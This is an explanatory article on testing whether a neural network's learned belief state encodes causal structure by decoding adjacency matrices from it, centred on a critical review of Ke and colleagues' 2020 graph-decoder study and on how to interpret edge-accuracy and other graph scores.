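# Testing whether a learned belief state holds causal structure by decoding a causal graph from it

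## What is a latent belief state, and why test it with a graph decoder?

A latent belief state is a vector of numbers in which a neural network summarizes what it has observed so far. A network that receives observations one at a time needs this summary because the next observation usually depends on more than the last one. If the observations come from a system of causes and effects, a good summary may hold information about which variable acts on which, even though the network never receives or outputs a diagram of the system. A graph decoder is a second network that researchers train to recover that diagram from the vector. They treat high accuracy on systems new to both networks as a sign that the vector holds causal structure.

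Networks can behave as if they had worked out causal structure. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave a recurrent network (one that carries a state forward from step to step) a new five-variable causal system in every episode. The network could set variables and observe the effects on the others. It then had to pick the variable that would take the highest value after a change from outside. It learned to do this even for systems it had not seen in training, and its inputs and outputs included no causal diagram. But the network's reward shows that it chose well and doesn't show what its internal state contains.

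### Causal graphs, and what correlation leaves open

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, each arrow running from a direct cause to its effect, with no cycles. Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate it with age (A), weekly hours of exercise (E) and cardiac health (H). Age affects both exercise and health, and exercise affects health, so the graph has the arrows A→E, A→H and E→H. An adjacency matrix records the same graph as a table of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever the row variable is a direct cause of the column variable:

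| Cause | A | E | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A structural causal model (SCM) adds the mechanisms. For each variable it has an equation that computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term, as Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) set out in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*. With invented numbers, and every variable measured as a deviation from its average, an SCM for the example could be:

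- A := U₁
- E := −A + U₂
- H := −2A + E + U₃

The three noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The sign := marks an assignment, in which the right-hand side sets the left-hand side and never the reverse.

Now suppose that someone has only a pile of records of A, E and H. In these records people who exercise more are healthier, even at a given age. That fits the SCM above, but it also fits one in which healthy people take up exercise:

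- A := U₁
- H := −3A + V₂
- E := 0.5A + 0.5H + V₃

Here V₂ has variance 2 and V₃ has variance 0.5. The two SCMs produce the same variances and correlations. Because everything is normally distributed, they also produce the same distribution of records, so more records of the same kind can never distinguish E→H from H→E.

Two graphs are Markov equivalent when they imply the same independences among their variables. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) explains that this happens exactly when the graphs have the same connections, ignoring direction, and the same colliders. A collider is a variable with arrows coming in from two others that have no arrow between them. Colliders can make some directions detectable from passive records. If age and exercise were unrelated and each affected health, health would be a collider, and the records could in principle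 reveal both arrows. Assumptions about the equations can also help identify direction. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note that when noise is added to a nonlinear effect, a model of the same form generally fits in only one direction.

An intervention distinguishes the two models when correlation cannot. It sets a variable from outside, which cuts that variable off from its usual causes. This removes every arrow into the variable in the graph and replaces its equation in the SCM with a constant. If a trial made people exercise 3 units more than average, their health would average 3 under the E→H model and 0 under the H→E model, where exercise does not affect health. Without the trial, people who exercise that much also tend to be younger, and both models predict that their health averages 6. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives an everyday example: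 open umbrellas suggest that it is raining, but closing them does not stop the rain.

### Belief as a distribution and belief as a vector

An observer who knows both SCMs might start with even odds between them. Passive records never change those odds. The observer then sees one record from the trial, in which a person of average age was made to exercise at 3 and had a health of 3. That outcome has about 13 times the probability density under the E→H model as under the H→E model, so by Bayes' rule the observer now gives E→H a probability of 93%. A second identical record raises this above 99%.

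That distribution over the possibilities, given everything observed so far, is a belief state in the exact sense. In the example, it is just two numbers. Without the shortlist, the observer would have to assign probabilities to all 25 graphs on three variables and to every possible strength of every effect. There are 29,281 graphs on five variables and about four quintillion on ten, so the exact distribution soon becomes impractical to write down.

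In "latent belief state", the term has its other sense, a learned vector meant to serve the same purpose as the distribution. Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, distinguish the probability distribution over states of the world given the history from a "surrogate representation" that encodes information about it. Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, use a more practical standard, counting any vector that is sufficient to predict future observations.

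A network can learn a latent belief state by being trained to predict what comes next. Its encoder updates the vector with each observation, the network uses the vector to make a prediction, and training adjusts the network to reduce its errors. Suppose the network has to predict health after an imposed change in exercise. The right answer is around 3 in an E→H system and around 0 in an H→E system, so the network predicts better if its vector encodes which system the earlier records favoured. Training therefore pushes the network to encode this even if nobody labels the systems.

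Gregor and colleagues argue that a vector that supports every one-step prediction perfectly also supports prediction of the whole future, because the probability of that future is a product of one-step predictions, each made from the updated vector. This holds for an optimal network. In practice, they note, when the last few frames of a scene almost determine the next frame, training does little to reward remembering anything older.

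In small, controlled cases, the learned vector comes close to the exact distribution. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next token in sequences from a process with three hidden states. For such a process, one can calculate the exact belief after any sequence, and the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression from the network's 64 internal numbers to the exact beliefs reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of beliefs and sequences, the regression sent every point to the middle of the triangle, which shows that the fitting alone did not produce the fractal.

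A second process gave a more telling result, because several of its distinct beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. A network that represented only what is needed to predict the next token could merge those beliefs, but this network kept them distinct. Distances between its representations, taken across all layers, followed distances between exact beliefs (R² of 0.95) far better than distances between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31). More recently, *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extended the linear finding to two processes that influence each other, with an R² of at least 0.992 for each.

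Still, a learned vector need not copy the whole distribution. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) found that as recurrent networks learned the value of actions, their hidden states came to share more information with beliefs about variables that mattered for control, and less with beliefs about variables that did not. The same should apply to causal direction. Distinguishing E→H from H→E does not help an encoder predict passive records, so if that is its only task, there is no reason to expect its vector to contain the distinction.

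### From a vector to a graph

A method that outputs a graph is easy to score by counting the entries in its adjacency matrix that match the true one. A latent belief vector can't be scored this way because its 64 or 192 coordinates have no assigned meaning, and two encoders trained from different random starts can arrange the same information quite differently.

Comparing the network's predictions with the truth under every possible intervention would test the network without examining the vector, but the number of interventions grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable takes two values, it can be left alone or set to either one, which makes 243 combinations for five variables and about 3.5 billion for twenty. In *Amortized Learning of Neural Causal Representations*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2020) rejected this method because it takes too much computation, and trained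 a graph decoder instead. Researchers had already trained decoders to recover other information from belief states, including an agent's position and maps of its surroundings.

A graph decoder is a special case of a probe, which is any small model that learns to predict a property from a network's internal numbers. Here the property is an adjacency matrix. The test has four steps:

1. Train the encoder to predict observations from many causal systems, each with its own graph. It never receives a graph as a label.
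2. Put a stop-gradient between the belief state and the decoder. Training works by sending an error signal backwards through a network and adjusting its weights to reduce the error; the stop-gradient ends that signal at the belief state, so that the decoder's errors cannot change the encoder.
3. Train the decoder on pairs of belief states and true graphs. The researchers know the true graphs because, as a rule, they generated the systems themselves.
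4. Score the decoder on systems whose graphs appeared in neither round of training.

The stop-gradient keeps the decoder's loss from training the encoder, so whatever the decoder finds in the vector got there through prediction alone. Without it, the encoder would be trained to store graphs, and a high score would show only that supervised training can teach a network to output them.

The last step also takes care, because a graph that seems new can be a relabelled copy of one used in training. Swapping the labels "age" and "exercise" changes the matrix but not the structure. Dasgupta and colleagues guarded against this by holding back 12 random graphs and every relabelled version of them, 408 graphs in all.

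### Present, accessible, used

The meaning of a good score is less obvious than the procedure. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, found that studies took good probe performance as a sign of the "quality" of a representation, or of the "readability" or "extractability" of information in it, often without defining these terms. Some also took it to explain how the network does its task. For graph decoding, it helps to separate three claims: that the information is present in the vector, that it is accessible there, and that the network uses it.

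Information about the graph is present if the vector varies with the graph, so that some decoder, however elaborate, could predict the graph better with the vector than without it. In Belinkov's formal account, training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between representation and property, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Even a network that only stored every record word for word would meet this condition, because the records from the exercise trial already favour E→H over H→E. Gregor and colleagues tested a memory that kept all past vectors. It very likely contained the information, yet their decoder recovered the map of the environment poorly. This led them to ask what a belief state is, and they suggested that it is a compact summary in an easily accessible form.

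Accessibility depends on how much computation the decoder must do to recover the causal structure. If a direction in the vector's space separates E→H systems from H→E systems, the decoder can read off the arrow from a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates. But it has to do the causal inference itself if the vector is just a collection of records. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a property that can be computed from a representation and one that the representation encodes. A linear probe can only take weighted sums, so it tests whether a property is encoded in an especially accessible form.

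Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) applied that stricter standard in *Transformers learn factored representations*, stating beforehand that recovering beliefs by a nonlinear transformation would not be enough for their hypothesis. They trained transformers on tokens that combined the outputs of five independent processes, with the combination hidden from the model. A joint belief about all five would take 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would take 10. The activations came to occupy about 10 dimensions, and a linear regression recovered each process's beliefs.

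The network uses the information only if its predictions depend on it. A decoding score cannot establish this, because the decoder is trained separately from the encoder and does not involve the part of the network that turns the vector into predictions. Barez and colleagues point out that a representation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later part of the network uses. To test for use, researchers need an activation edit, which changes the network's internal numbers rather than intervening on the causal system. In the running example, they would alter the belief state until the decoder's output flipped from E→H to H→E, then have the network predict health when an intervention sets exercise to 3 units. If the network relies on what the decoder found, its prediction should fall from 3 towards 0. If the prediction stays at 3, the decoder may have found information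 that the network does not use, or the edit may have missed a second copy of it.

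## How did the first graph-decoder test work, and what did it find?

Ke and colleagues, at DeepMind and the Montreal institute Mila, published what appears to be the first graph-decoder test in August 2020. Their new step was to train a network without graph labels and then decode a causal graph from its belief state. They modelled their metric on the map decoding by Gregor and colleagues. Dasgupta and colleagues had already trained a network on many causal systems but had not extracted a graph from it. Ke and colleagues also mention an earlier system that output graphs, but it was trained with the true graphs as labels. An anonymous earlier version of their paper, *Neural Causal Induction from Interventions*, comes from an April 2020 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR and reports the same accuracies.

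### The causal systems

At the start of each training episode, a program draws a new causal system with five binary variables. The system's graph and mechanisms stay the same until the episode ends. At every step, the program picks a variable at random, sets it to a random value and draws values for the other four. The encoder receives the chosen variable's index and all five values. Effects are immediate, so the order of the records carries no information.

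One formula generates all the data. It gives the probability that variable i takes the higher of its two values:

P(Xᵢ = 1) = sigmoid[ wᵢ · β · ( Σⱼ Uⱼᵢ Mⱼᵢ xⱼ + bᵢ ) ], where the sum runs over every j smaller than i

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other terms are:

- Mⱼᵢ is 1 if there is an arrow from variable j to variable i, and 0 if not. M is therefore the adjacency matrix that the decoder has to recover.
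- Uⱼᵢ is +1 or −1 and determines whether a cause pushes its effect towards the same value or the opposite one.
- bᵢ is either 1 − n or n − 1, where n is the number of direct causes of variable i.
- β is always 5 and makes the mechanisms nearly deterministic.
- wᵢ is 0 for the variable under intervention and 1 for the rest. A value of 0 wipes out everything else in the bracket, so the variable becomes a fair coin toss.

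Ke and colleagues describe the result as a soft network of AND and OR gates, which is accurate if the two values are −1 and +1. For a variable with two direct causes, both with U = +1, and b = −1, the sum in the inner bracket is 1 when both causes are +1 and −1 or lower otherwise. The variable is then +1 with a probability of 99.3% when both causes are +1 and at most 0.7% otherwise, which makes it an AND gate. If b is +1 instead, the variable is +1 unless both causes are −1, which makes it an OR gate. A variable with one cause copies or reverses it, and a variable with no causes takes the same value 99.3% of the time.

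Such a system therefore hardly ever changes without intervention, so nearly all the evidence about its graph comes from interventions. Ke and colleagues argue that these interventions make the true graph identifiable in principle, citing *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012). If each experiment randomizes one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables, provided that there are no hidden variables, selection bias or feedback cycles. For five variables, that means four experiments. But each of those experiments can include many records, while an episode of 100 steps has only about 20 records for interventions on each variable.

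A hundred records are too few to distinguish some graphs. Suppose that X₁ has no causes and normally sits at −1, X₂ copies X₁, and X₃ copies X₂. A rival system adds an arrow from X₁ to X₃ and makes X₃ an OR gate. Setting X₁ to +1 switches on the other two variables in both systems, and setting X₂ to +1 switches on X₃ in both. The systems behave differently only when X₁ is +1 while X₂ is −1, which requires one of the mechanisms to slip. With a slip rate of 0.7%, only about one episode in eight would contain such a record, so even exact Bayesian inference would get some arrows wrong. Ke and colleagues don't estimate how many, so it is unclear how close any of their scores came to the best achievable score.

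### The three modules

Ke and colleagues called their network a causal relational network. Its first module, the attentive relational model, contains five small networks, one for each variable, which each use their own variable's value to predict the other four. Each variable therefore gets four predictions, which an attention network weights. The rationale is that a variable's direct causes and effects should predict it better than distant variables do. Another network turns the weighted result into final predictions, and their errors are used to train the module. The module ignores its prediction for the variable under intervention, because that value comes from a coin toss and doesn't depend on the graph.

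The second module computes the belief state and has nothing to learn. It adds the relational model's output for the current record, Oₜ, to a running total:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + Oₜ

Addition gives the same total in any order, so it suits records whose order doesn't matter. Ke and colleagues note that a more complex recurrent network could also combine the records, but it would be hard to make it ignore their order. Addition also fits Bayesian updating, because Bayes' rule becomes addition when written in logarithms. In the exercise example, each record from the trial multiplied the odds on E→H by about 13, which is the same as adding the logarithm of 13 to the log-odds. If Oₜ contained the log-likelihood of the record under each candidate system, the running total would be an exact belief state, apart from the starting odds and a normalizing constant.

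The third module, the graph decoder, is an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory that it can update or preserve at each step. It takes hₜ through a stop-gradient and outputs the adjacency matrix as a flat list, one entry at a time, with each entry giving the probability that an arrow exists. For scoring, a probability above one half counts as an arrow.

The decoder outputs the graph as a sequence, so each entry can depend on earlier ones. Ke and colleagues trained it by teacher forcing, in which the decoder receives the correct value of each entry before predicting the next, whatever its own output was. For evaluation they switched to free running, in which the decoder continues from its own earlier outputs. *Flipped Classroom* (2022) explains that teacher forcing speeds up training because early mistakes don't accumulate, but the model never trains on its own imperfect outputs, so small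 errors can disrupt it later. Free-running evaluation also makes a graph decoder's score fairer. Under teacher forcing, the correct entries supplied to the decoder would help it predict the rest, since an arrow from X₁ to X₂, for example, rules out one from X₂ to X₁.

### What the belief state was trained to do

In the design Ke and colleagues describe, the relational model predicts each value from the other values in the same record, without using the belief state. The running total goes only to the graph decoder. So the usual reason to expect causal structure in a belief state, that the network needs that structure for prediction, doesn't apply here.

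Suppose that the signs U and the two choices of b in the formula are equally likely. Swapping the labels −1 and +1 on any one variable then turns each system into another that is just as likely. So, averaged over all systems, every combination of five values is equally common, and four values in a record give no information about the fifth. Earlier records from the same episode would help, because they show which system is in force, but the relational model cannot access them. On this description, learning about causal graphs would not improve the encoder's performance on the prediction task.

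The program may have differed from the description, but the workshop version raises a related problem. The vector added to the running total comes from a small network separate from the branch that makes the predictions. The prediction errors don't reach that network, and the stop-gradient blocks the decoder's errors. As described, nothing trains the network, so the belief state is a sum of vectors from a network with random weights. That sum could still work as a tally of the records, from which a trained decoder might infer the graph by itself. Running the same decoder on an untrained encoder would show how much the encoder's training contributed, but neither version reports that control.

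### The results

Ke and colleagues trained every version for 20,000 updates and measured edge accuracy, the share of adjacency-matrix entries that the decoder gets right. They compared the full model with three variants:

| Version | What it was meant to test | Edge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | How well the graph can be decoded | About 90% after 100 records |
| Belief state set to zero | Whether the decoder can produce the graph without the belief state | About 60% or below |
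| LSTM baseline, trained with graph labels | Whether the relational model is needed | About 70% |
| Full model without the stop-gradient | How much graph labels would help the encoder | 95% |

The full model's accuracy also rose within each episode, and by the end of training it went from a little over 60% to about 90% as records came in. This is the best evidence in the study that the belief state carries information about the particular graph. The decoder's weights are the same at the first step and the hundredth, and only the belief state it receives changes, so the extra 30 points or so must come from the belief state. Ke and colleagues attribute the initial 60% to the decoder having learned that the graphs contain no cycles. It could also have learned how common arrows are, which would help before any records arrived.

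The zero-belief control tests the same question more directly. Ke and colleagues kept the architecture but replaced the belief state with zeros. Accuracy stayed around or below 60% throughout training, and they concluded that the belief state was crucial to decoding the graph. That conclusion follows, but the control is weak because almost any record of the data, trained or not, would beat a vector of zeros. The control also adds little to what the curve within an episode already shows. If the running total starts from zero, the full model's decoder has much the same input before the first record arrives, and it scores about the same.

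For the LSTM baseline, Ke and colleagues replaced the relational model with a fully connected network and an LSTM. This version had no prediction task, so they trained the encoder on the decoder's errors instead. Although the baseline learned directly from the true graphs, it stayed at around 70%. They took this as evidence that the relational model is needed to extract causal relationships. But the baseline changed both the architecture and the training signal, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible.

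The baseline scored 70%, about 10 points above the zero-belief control, even though Ke and colleagues report that its accuracy improved neither over the course of an episode nor with further training. A network that does no better after 100 records than after a few is making little use of them, so some of the 10 points may come from better guesses about what graphs look like in general. If so, a decoder can score above 60% without evidence about the particular graph, and the full model's real gain is smaller than 30 points.

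Removing the stop-gradient from the full model raised its accuracy from 90% to 95%. Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) had made the same comparison two months earlier in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*. They trained agents to explore a room full of coloured objects, then trained a decoder to answer questions about the room from an agent's internal state. For the best predictive agent, the decoder correctly named the shape of the object with a given colour 72% of the time. Without the stop-gradient it was right 96% of the time, which Das and colleagues treated as an upper bound. The five-point gap in the causal study is small compared with this 24-point gap. The causal study's results mean that the records contained enough information for an accuracy of at least 95%, and that an encoder trained without graph labels made most of that information available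 to the decoder.

### What the paper leaves out

Ke and colleagues don't report how many arrows the graphs had, which makes the 90% accuracy hard to interpret. If arrows are rare, a decoder can score well by leaving most of them out. The paper also doesn't specify whether the score includes all 25 entries of the matrix or leaves out the five on the diagonal, which are always zero because no variable causes itself.

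In the formula, a variable's causes always have lower numbers than the variable itself, so only 10 of the 25 entries can be 1. Unless the program shuffled the labels before passing on the data, the decoder could learn that the other 15 are always zero. Ke and colleagues don't mention shuffling.

Ke and colleagues describe the test graphs as unseen, but unlike Dasgupta and colleagues, they don't describe holding any graphs back from training. If they held none back, the test graphs were probably not new, because ten possible arrows make only 1,024 graphs. With 20,000 updates and a batch size of 8, training would have covered about 160,000 episodes, or roughly 156 per graph on average. The choices of signs and gates raise the number of distinct systems to about 828,000, so many of the test systems could still have been new even if their graphs were not.

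Ke and colleagues' only control for the information in the belief state is the zero vector. They don't train a decoder on the raw records or compare their results with an established method of causal discovery, and they don't report varying the decoder's size. Das and colleagues did vary it, and found that deeper decoders, up to 12 layers, extracted more from their best agent, but that no depth helped with an agent that had no prediction task. Their decoder also scored well above chance on combinations of colour and shape that were not in its training data.

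Finally, Ke and colleagues write that they evaluate both the prediction of intervention outcomes and the decoded graph, but they report results only for the graph. A prediction score would have shown whether the encoder had learned its own task. Without one, we can't link what the decoder found to anything the encoder learned by predicting.

### The move to direct training

In later work, *Learning to Induce Causal Structure*, Ke, Chiappa and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to turn a whole dataset into an adjacency matrix. Its encoder still summarizes the data in vectors, and its decoder still outputs the matrix entry by entry. But there is no stop-gradient, and the true graphs serve as labels for the entire network. It is therefore a method for finding causal graphs, not a test of what a network learns from prediction alone. Lorch, Sussex and colleagues (2022), in *Amortized Inference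 for Causal Structure Learning*, also trained a model to predict causal structure directly from data.

*Learning to Induce Causal Structure* supplies many of the details missing from the 2020 study. It puts the variables in random order, states the density of the graphs, and includes a baseline that predicts no arrows. On five-variable graphs with an average of 2.5 arrows, that baseline makes 2.5 errors per graph. The trained model made 0.12 errors when the mechanisms were linear and 0.98 when small random neural networks generated discrete data. It had 1,500 records for each graph, compared with the 100 used for the 90% figure. After training only on artificial systems, it made five or six errors on an 11-variable model of protein signalling, where the baseline makes 17.

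Ke, Chiappa and colleagues also found that writing out the flattened matrix one entry at a time was too hard for their newer system's decoder to learn alone. They added a second training task, in which a small network predicts each variable's direct causes and effects straight from its summary vector. The 2020 decoder also wrote out a flattened matrix but had no such second task, so some of its errors may have come from the decoder rather than from gaps in the belief state.

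## What does an edge-accuracy figure mean?

An edge accuracy of 90% is hard to interpret without knowing the floor and the ceiling. The floor is the score a decoder reaches with no information about the particular graph, and the ceiling is the score the best possible decoder would reach from the same records. Both depend on how the researchers sampled their graphs and which matrix entries they counted.

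### The floor

If a graph has five variables in a fixed order and each of the ten possible arrows is present half the time, its adjacency matrix has 5 ones and 20 zeros on average. A decoder that always predicts "no arrow" therefore gets 80% of the 25 entries right on average. But the five diagonal entries and the ten entries for arrows that would run backwards are always 0. On the ten entries that can vary, the same decoder averages 50%.

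Now suppose that a better decoder scores 90% over all 25 entries. It makes 2.5 errors per graph. If it has learned the 15 constant entries, all of those errors fall among the other ten, where its accuracy is only 75%. Rescaling against the floor removes the discrepancy:

share of possible gain = (score − floor) / (100% − floor)

Over 25 entries this gives (90 − 80) / 20 = 0.5, and over ten entries (75 − 50) / 50 = 0.5.

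In the 2020 study, Ke and colleagues set the belief state to zero and still measured an edge accuracy of about 60%, which leaves about 40 points of possible gain. The full model, at 90%, achieves 0.75 of that gain. The model without the stop-gradient, at 95%, achieves 0.88, and the LSTM baseline, at 70%, achieves 0.25.

The 60% floor also suggests which entries the score covers. Over all 25 entries, a decoder that had learned a fixed order would score at least 80% without any belief state, because it would get the 15 constant entries and at least half of the other ten right. A 60% floor fits better with a score over only the ten variable entries, with arrows present about 40% or 60% of the time. If the program shuffled the labels, other combinations of scored entries and arrow frequency would fit.

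Random guessing can also score well on other measures. *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?* (Petersen, 2024) compares a five-variable graph that joins eight of the ten pairs with 1,000 random graphs that each join seven. Ignoring direction, the random graphs had a median precision of 0.86 (the share of predicted connections that are real) and a median recall of 0.75 (the share of real connections that are predicted). Under random guessing, expected precision equals the share of pairs joined in the true graph, and expected recall equals the share joined in the guess. Guessing more connections therefore raises expected recall without lowering expected precision. If the true graph joins five of the ten pairs, a guess that joins all ten gets an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of two-thirds.

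Petersen recommends reporting the score of random graphs with about as many arrows as the method's output. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) does this, and also counts how often the random graph does at least as well as the method.

Random graphs are too weak a baseline for a graph decoder, though, because a decoder trained on thousands of true graphs can learn whatever they have in common. In the fixed-order example, a random graph with five arrows would get 62.5% of the 20 off-diagonal entries right on average, while answering "no arrow" for every entry would get 75%. A fairer baseline is a decoder trained on the same graphs but given no information about the particular graph it is decoding, as in the zero-belief control.

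### From entries to whole graphs

At 90% accuracy over ten entries, a decoder makes one error per graph on average. If the errors are independent, it gets the whole graph right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If they aren't, the whole-graph rate could be anywhere from 0% to 90% with the same edge accuracy. It is 0% if every graph has exactly one error, and 90% if one graph in ten is wrong in every entry.

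Entries that look reasonable one at a time can also make an impossible graph. In *A Meta-Learning Approach to Bayesian Causal Discovery*, Dhir, Ashman and colleagues (2024) tested models on two variables that were always causally connected, but the data could not reveal the direction. A sound model should choose each direction half the time. The model by Lorch and colleagues gives each arrow a separate probability, and 32% of the graphs sampled from it had no arrow, while 19% had arrows both ways. The model from *Learning to Induce Causal Structure*, in which each entry can depend on earlier ones, chose the two valid graphs 49% and 51% of the time. The 2020 decoder can in principle avoid impossible graphs too, because its entries can also depend on earlier ones.

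### Markov equivalence and the ceiling

Without some knowledge of the equations relating the variables, observational data can identify a causal graph only up to its Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. The test for equivalence, which compares the graphs' connections and colliders, comes from Verma and Pearl's *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (1990).

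With three variables, the graphs X→Y→Z, X←Y←Z and X←Y→Z form one class, because in each of them X and Z are related but become independent once Y is known. In X→Y←Z, X and Z are independent until Y is known, so this graph is in a class of its own. The 25 graphs on three variables fall into 11 classes. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (Gillispie, 2013) counts classes for up to ten variables and finds that the ratio of classes to graphs appears to approach 0.267. That is an average of fewer than four graphs per class, and the most common class size is one.

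With two connected variables, X→Y and Y→X belong to the same equivalence class. If both are equally common and the equations fit equally well either way, the highest expected accuracy on direction is 50%, even for a decoder reading a perfect belief state.

Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* by training the model from *Learning to Induce Causal Structure* on thousands of two-variable datasets with 1,500 records each. The model did no better than chance on linear systems with normally distributed noise. Most of the trained models made few errors on systems whose equations break the symmetry, such as those with nonlinear effects and added noise.

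The ceiling also depends on which kinds of system the decoder was trained on. Montagna and colleagues constructed a linear system with the arrow X→Y and a nonlinear system with the arrow Y→X that produce exactly the same distribution of records. A network trained on only one kind of system could identify the direction in new data of that kind, but the accuracy of a network trained on an equal mixture of both fell to chance. The ceiling for the same records can therefore be 100% in one experiment and 50% in another.

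### The exact posterior as a target

Even when interventions make a graph identifiable in principle, a finite number of records usually leaves some doubt. A perfect belief state would hold the exact posterior, which is the probability of each graph given the records. In the exercise example, the posterior for E→H was 93% after one record from the trial. A decoder that gives 93% has extracted all the available information, while one that gives 100% overstates the evidence but gets the same edge accuracy.

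The usual training method also aims at the posterior. *Learning to Induce Causal Structure* (Ke et al.) shows that a model with unlimited capacity minimizes its expected log loss by reproducing the exact posterior given its input. The same argument applies to a decoder whose input is a belief state, but its target is the posterior given the belief state. If the belief state has lost information, this posterior is less certain than the one given the records.

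For small systems, researchers can calculate the exact posterior by going through every graph. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) does this for all 29,281 acyclic graphs on five variables to check an approximate method. The systems in the 2020 study would be easier, because fixing the order leaves only 1,024 graphs and each variable's values can be scored separately given its causes. If the program chose the arrows, signs and gates independently, scoring 222 possible mechanisms across the five variables would cover every case. Ke and colleagues could therefore have calculated the highest achievable accuracy and compared their 90% with it.

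Without the exact posterior, researchers usually compare a method's output with the single true graph, which can penalize a method for getting the posterior right. Suppose an arrow has a 30% probability given the records. Graphs sampled from the exact posterior get that entry wrong 42% of the time (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3), whereas a method that always leaves the arrow out is wrong only 30% of the time. Dhir and colleagues object to averaging scores over sampled graphs because the average does not reflect how good a prediction based on the posterior's uncertainty would be.

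Karimi Mamaghan, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Considerations in the Evaluation of Bayesian Causal Discovery*, compared several algorithms on five-variable linear systems for which they could calculate the posterior. With five records, the exact posterior scored worse on the standard metrics than some of the algorithms approximating it. The graph metrics' ranking of the algorithms also had little or no relation to how close each came to the posterior over graphs. With 100 records, the two rankings agreed much better, especially when the graph was identifiable. A graph decoder's scores are therefore least reliable for comparing belief states early in an episode, when many graphs are still plausible.

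One partial remedy is to score equivalence classes instead of graphs. *SVI-DAG* (2026) converts both the true graph and the sampled graphs to a form that leaves undetermined edge directions open, so a method isn't penalized for choosing the wrong member of the right class. This scoring makes sense for passive records from linear systems with normal noise. When the records include interventions, it would discard directions that the belief state could have held.

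### When the variable order gives direction away

If causes are always numbered before their effects, an arrow between X₂ and X₄ can only run from X₂ to X₄. A decoder can learn this rule from its training graphs and then only has to work out which pairs are joined. In the exercise example, if the order is always age, exercise, health, the decoder never has to choose between E→H and H→E.

A fixed order also removes the ambiguity of Markov equivalence. Equivalent graphs have the same connections and differ only in the directions of some of them, so at most one graph in each class fits the order. Passive records could then in principle be enough to identify the whole graph, unless some effects cancel exactly. A high score under a fixed order is therefore evidence that the belief state holds the connections, but not that it holds their directions. This applies to the 2020 study unless its program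 shuffled the labels.

Shuffling the variable labels, as *Learning to Induce Causal Structure* (Ke et al.) does, fixes the leak. Researchers can then score direction separately, as the share of correctly joined pairs whose arrow points the right way. To check a decoder that has already been trained, they can relabel the variables in the test systems and see whether accuracy drops.

The order of the variables can affect conventional methods as well. *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2022) found that many common algorithms for discrete data are more sensitive to this order than to the sample size or the algorithm's settings. Researchers who compare a decoder with such an algorithm should shuffle the variables for both.

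### Other scores for a decoded graph

Edge accuracy turns each probability into a yes or no. Four other scores are common:

- **ROC AUC** is the probability that a randomly chosen real arrow gets a higher score than a randomly chosen absent one.
- **Average precision** ranks all possible arrows by score, calculates at each real arrow what share of the list so far is real, and averages the results.
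- **Structural Hamming distance (SHD)** is the number of arrows to add, remove or reverse to turn the decoded graph into the true one.
- **Log loss** is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to the true graph, averaged over graphs. With logarithms to base 2, its unit is the bit.

The table shows their floors for the fixed-order example, where the graph has five of the ten possible arrows. The decoder has learned the order but has no information about the particular graph, so it gives each possible arrow a probability of 50% and each impossible one 0%. For edge accuracy and SHD, it predicts no arrows.

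| Score | Ten entries that can vary | 20 off-diagonal entries | All 25 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge accuracy | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| ROC AUC | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Average precision | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SHD | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Log loss | 10 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits |

A decoder reaches a ROC AUC of 0.83 here just by ranking possible arrows above impossible ones, so the 0.5 often described as chance is too low a baseline. Leaving out the easy entries reduces this problem. *CausalCompass* (2026), a benchmark for data recorded over time, excludes the diagonal because a variable's effect on its own future is typically the easiest link to infer.

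In large, sparse graphs, ROC AUC can also be high when many false arrows rank above the real ones. Suppose a decoder ranks a fifth of the absent arrows above all the real ones and the rest below them. ROC AUC is then 0.80 for any size of graph. With five variables and five real arrows, 3 false arrows rank above the real ones, and average precision is 0.47. With 20 variables and 20 real arrows, 72 do, and average precision is 0.12. This is why *Mask2Cause* (2026) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, for sparse graphs.

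But the chance level of average precision, measured by shuffling the labels, also falls in this example, from 0.25 to 0.05. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025), which decodes graphs from a pretrained model of tables, reports that as the number of variables grows, ROC AUC stays stable and average precision falls. The lower chance level alone can cause part of such a fall.

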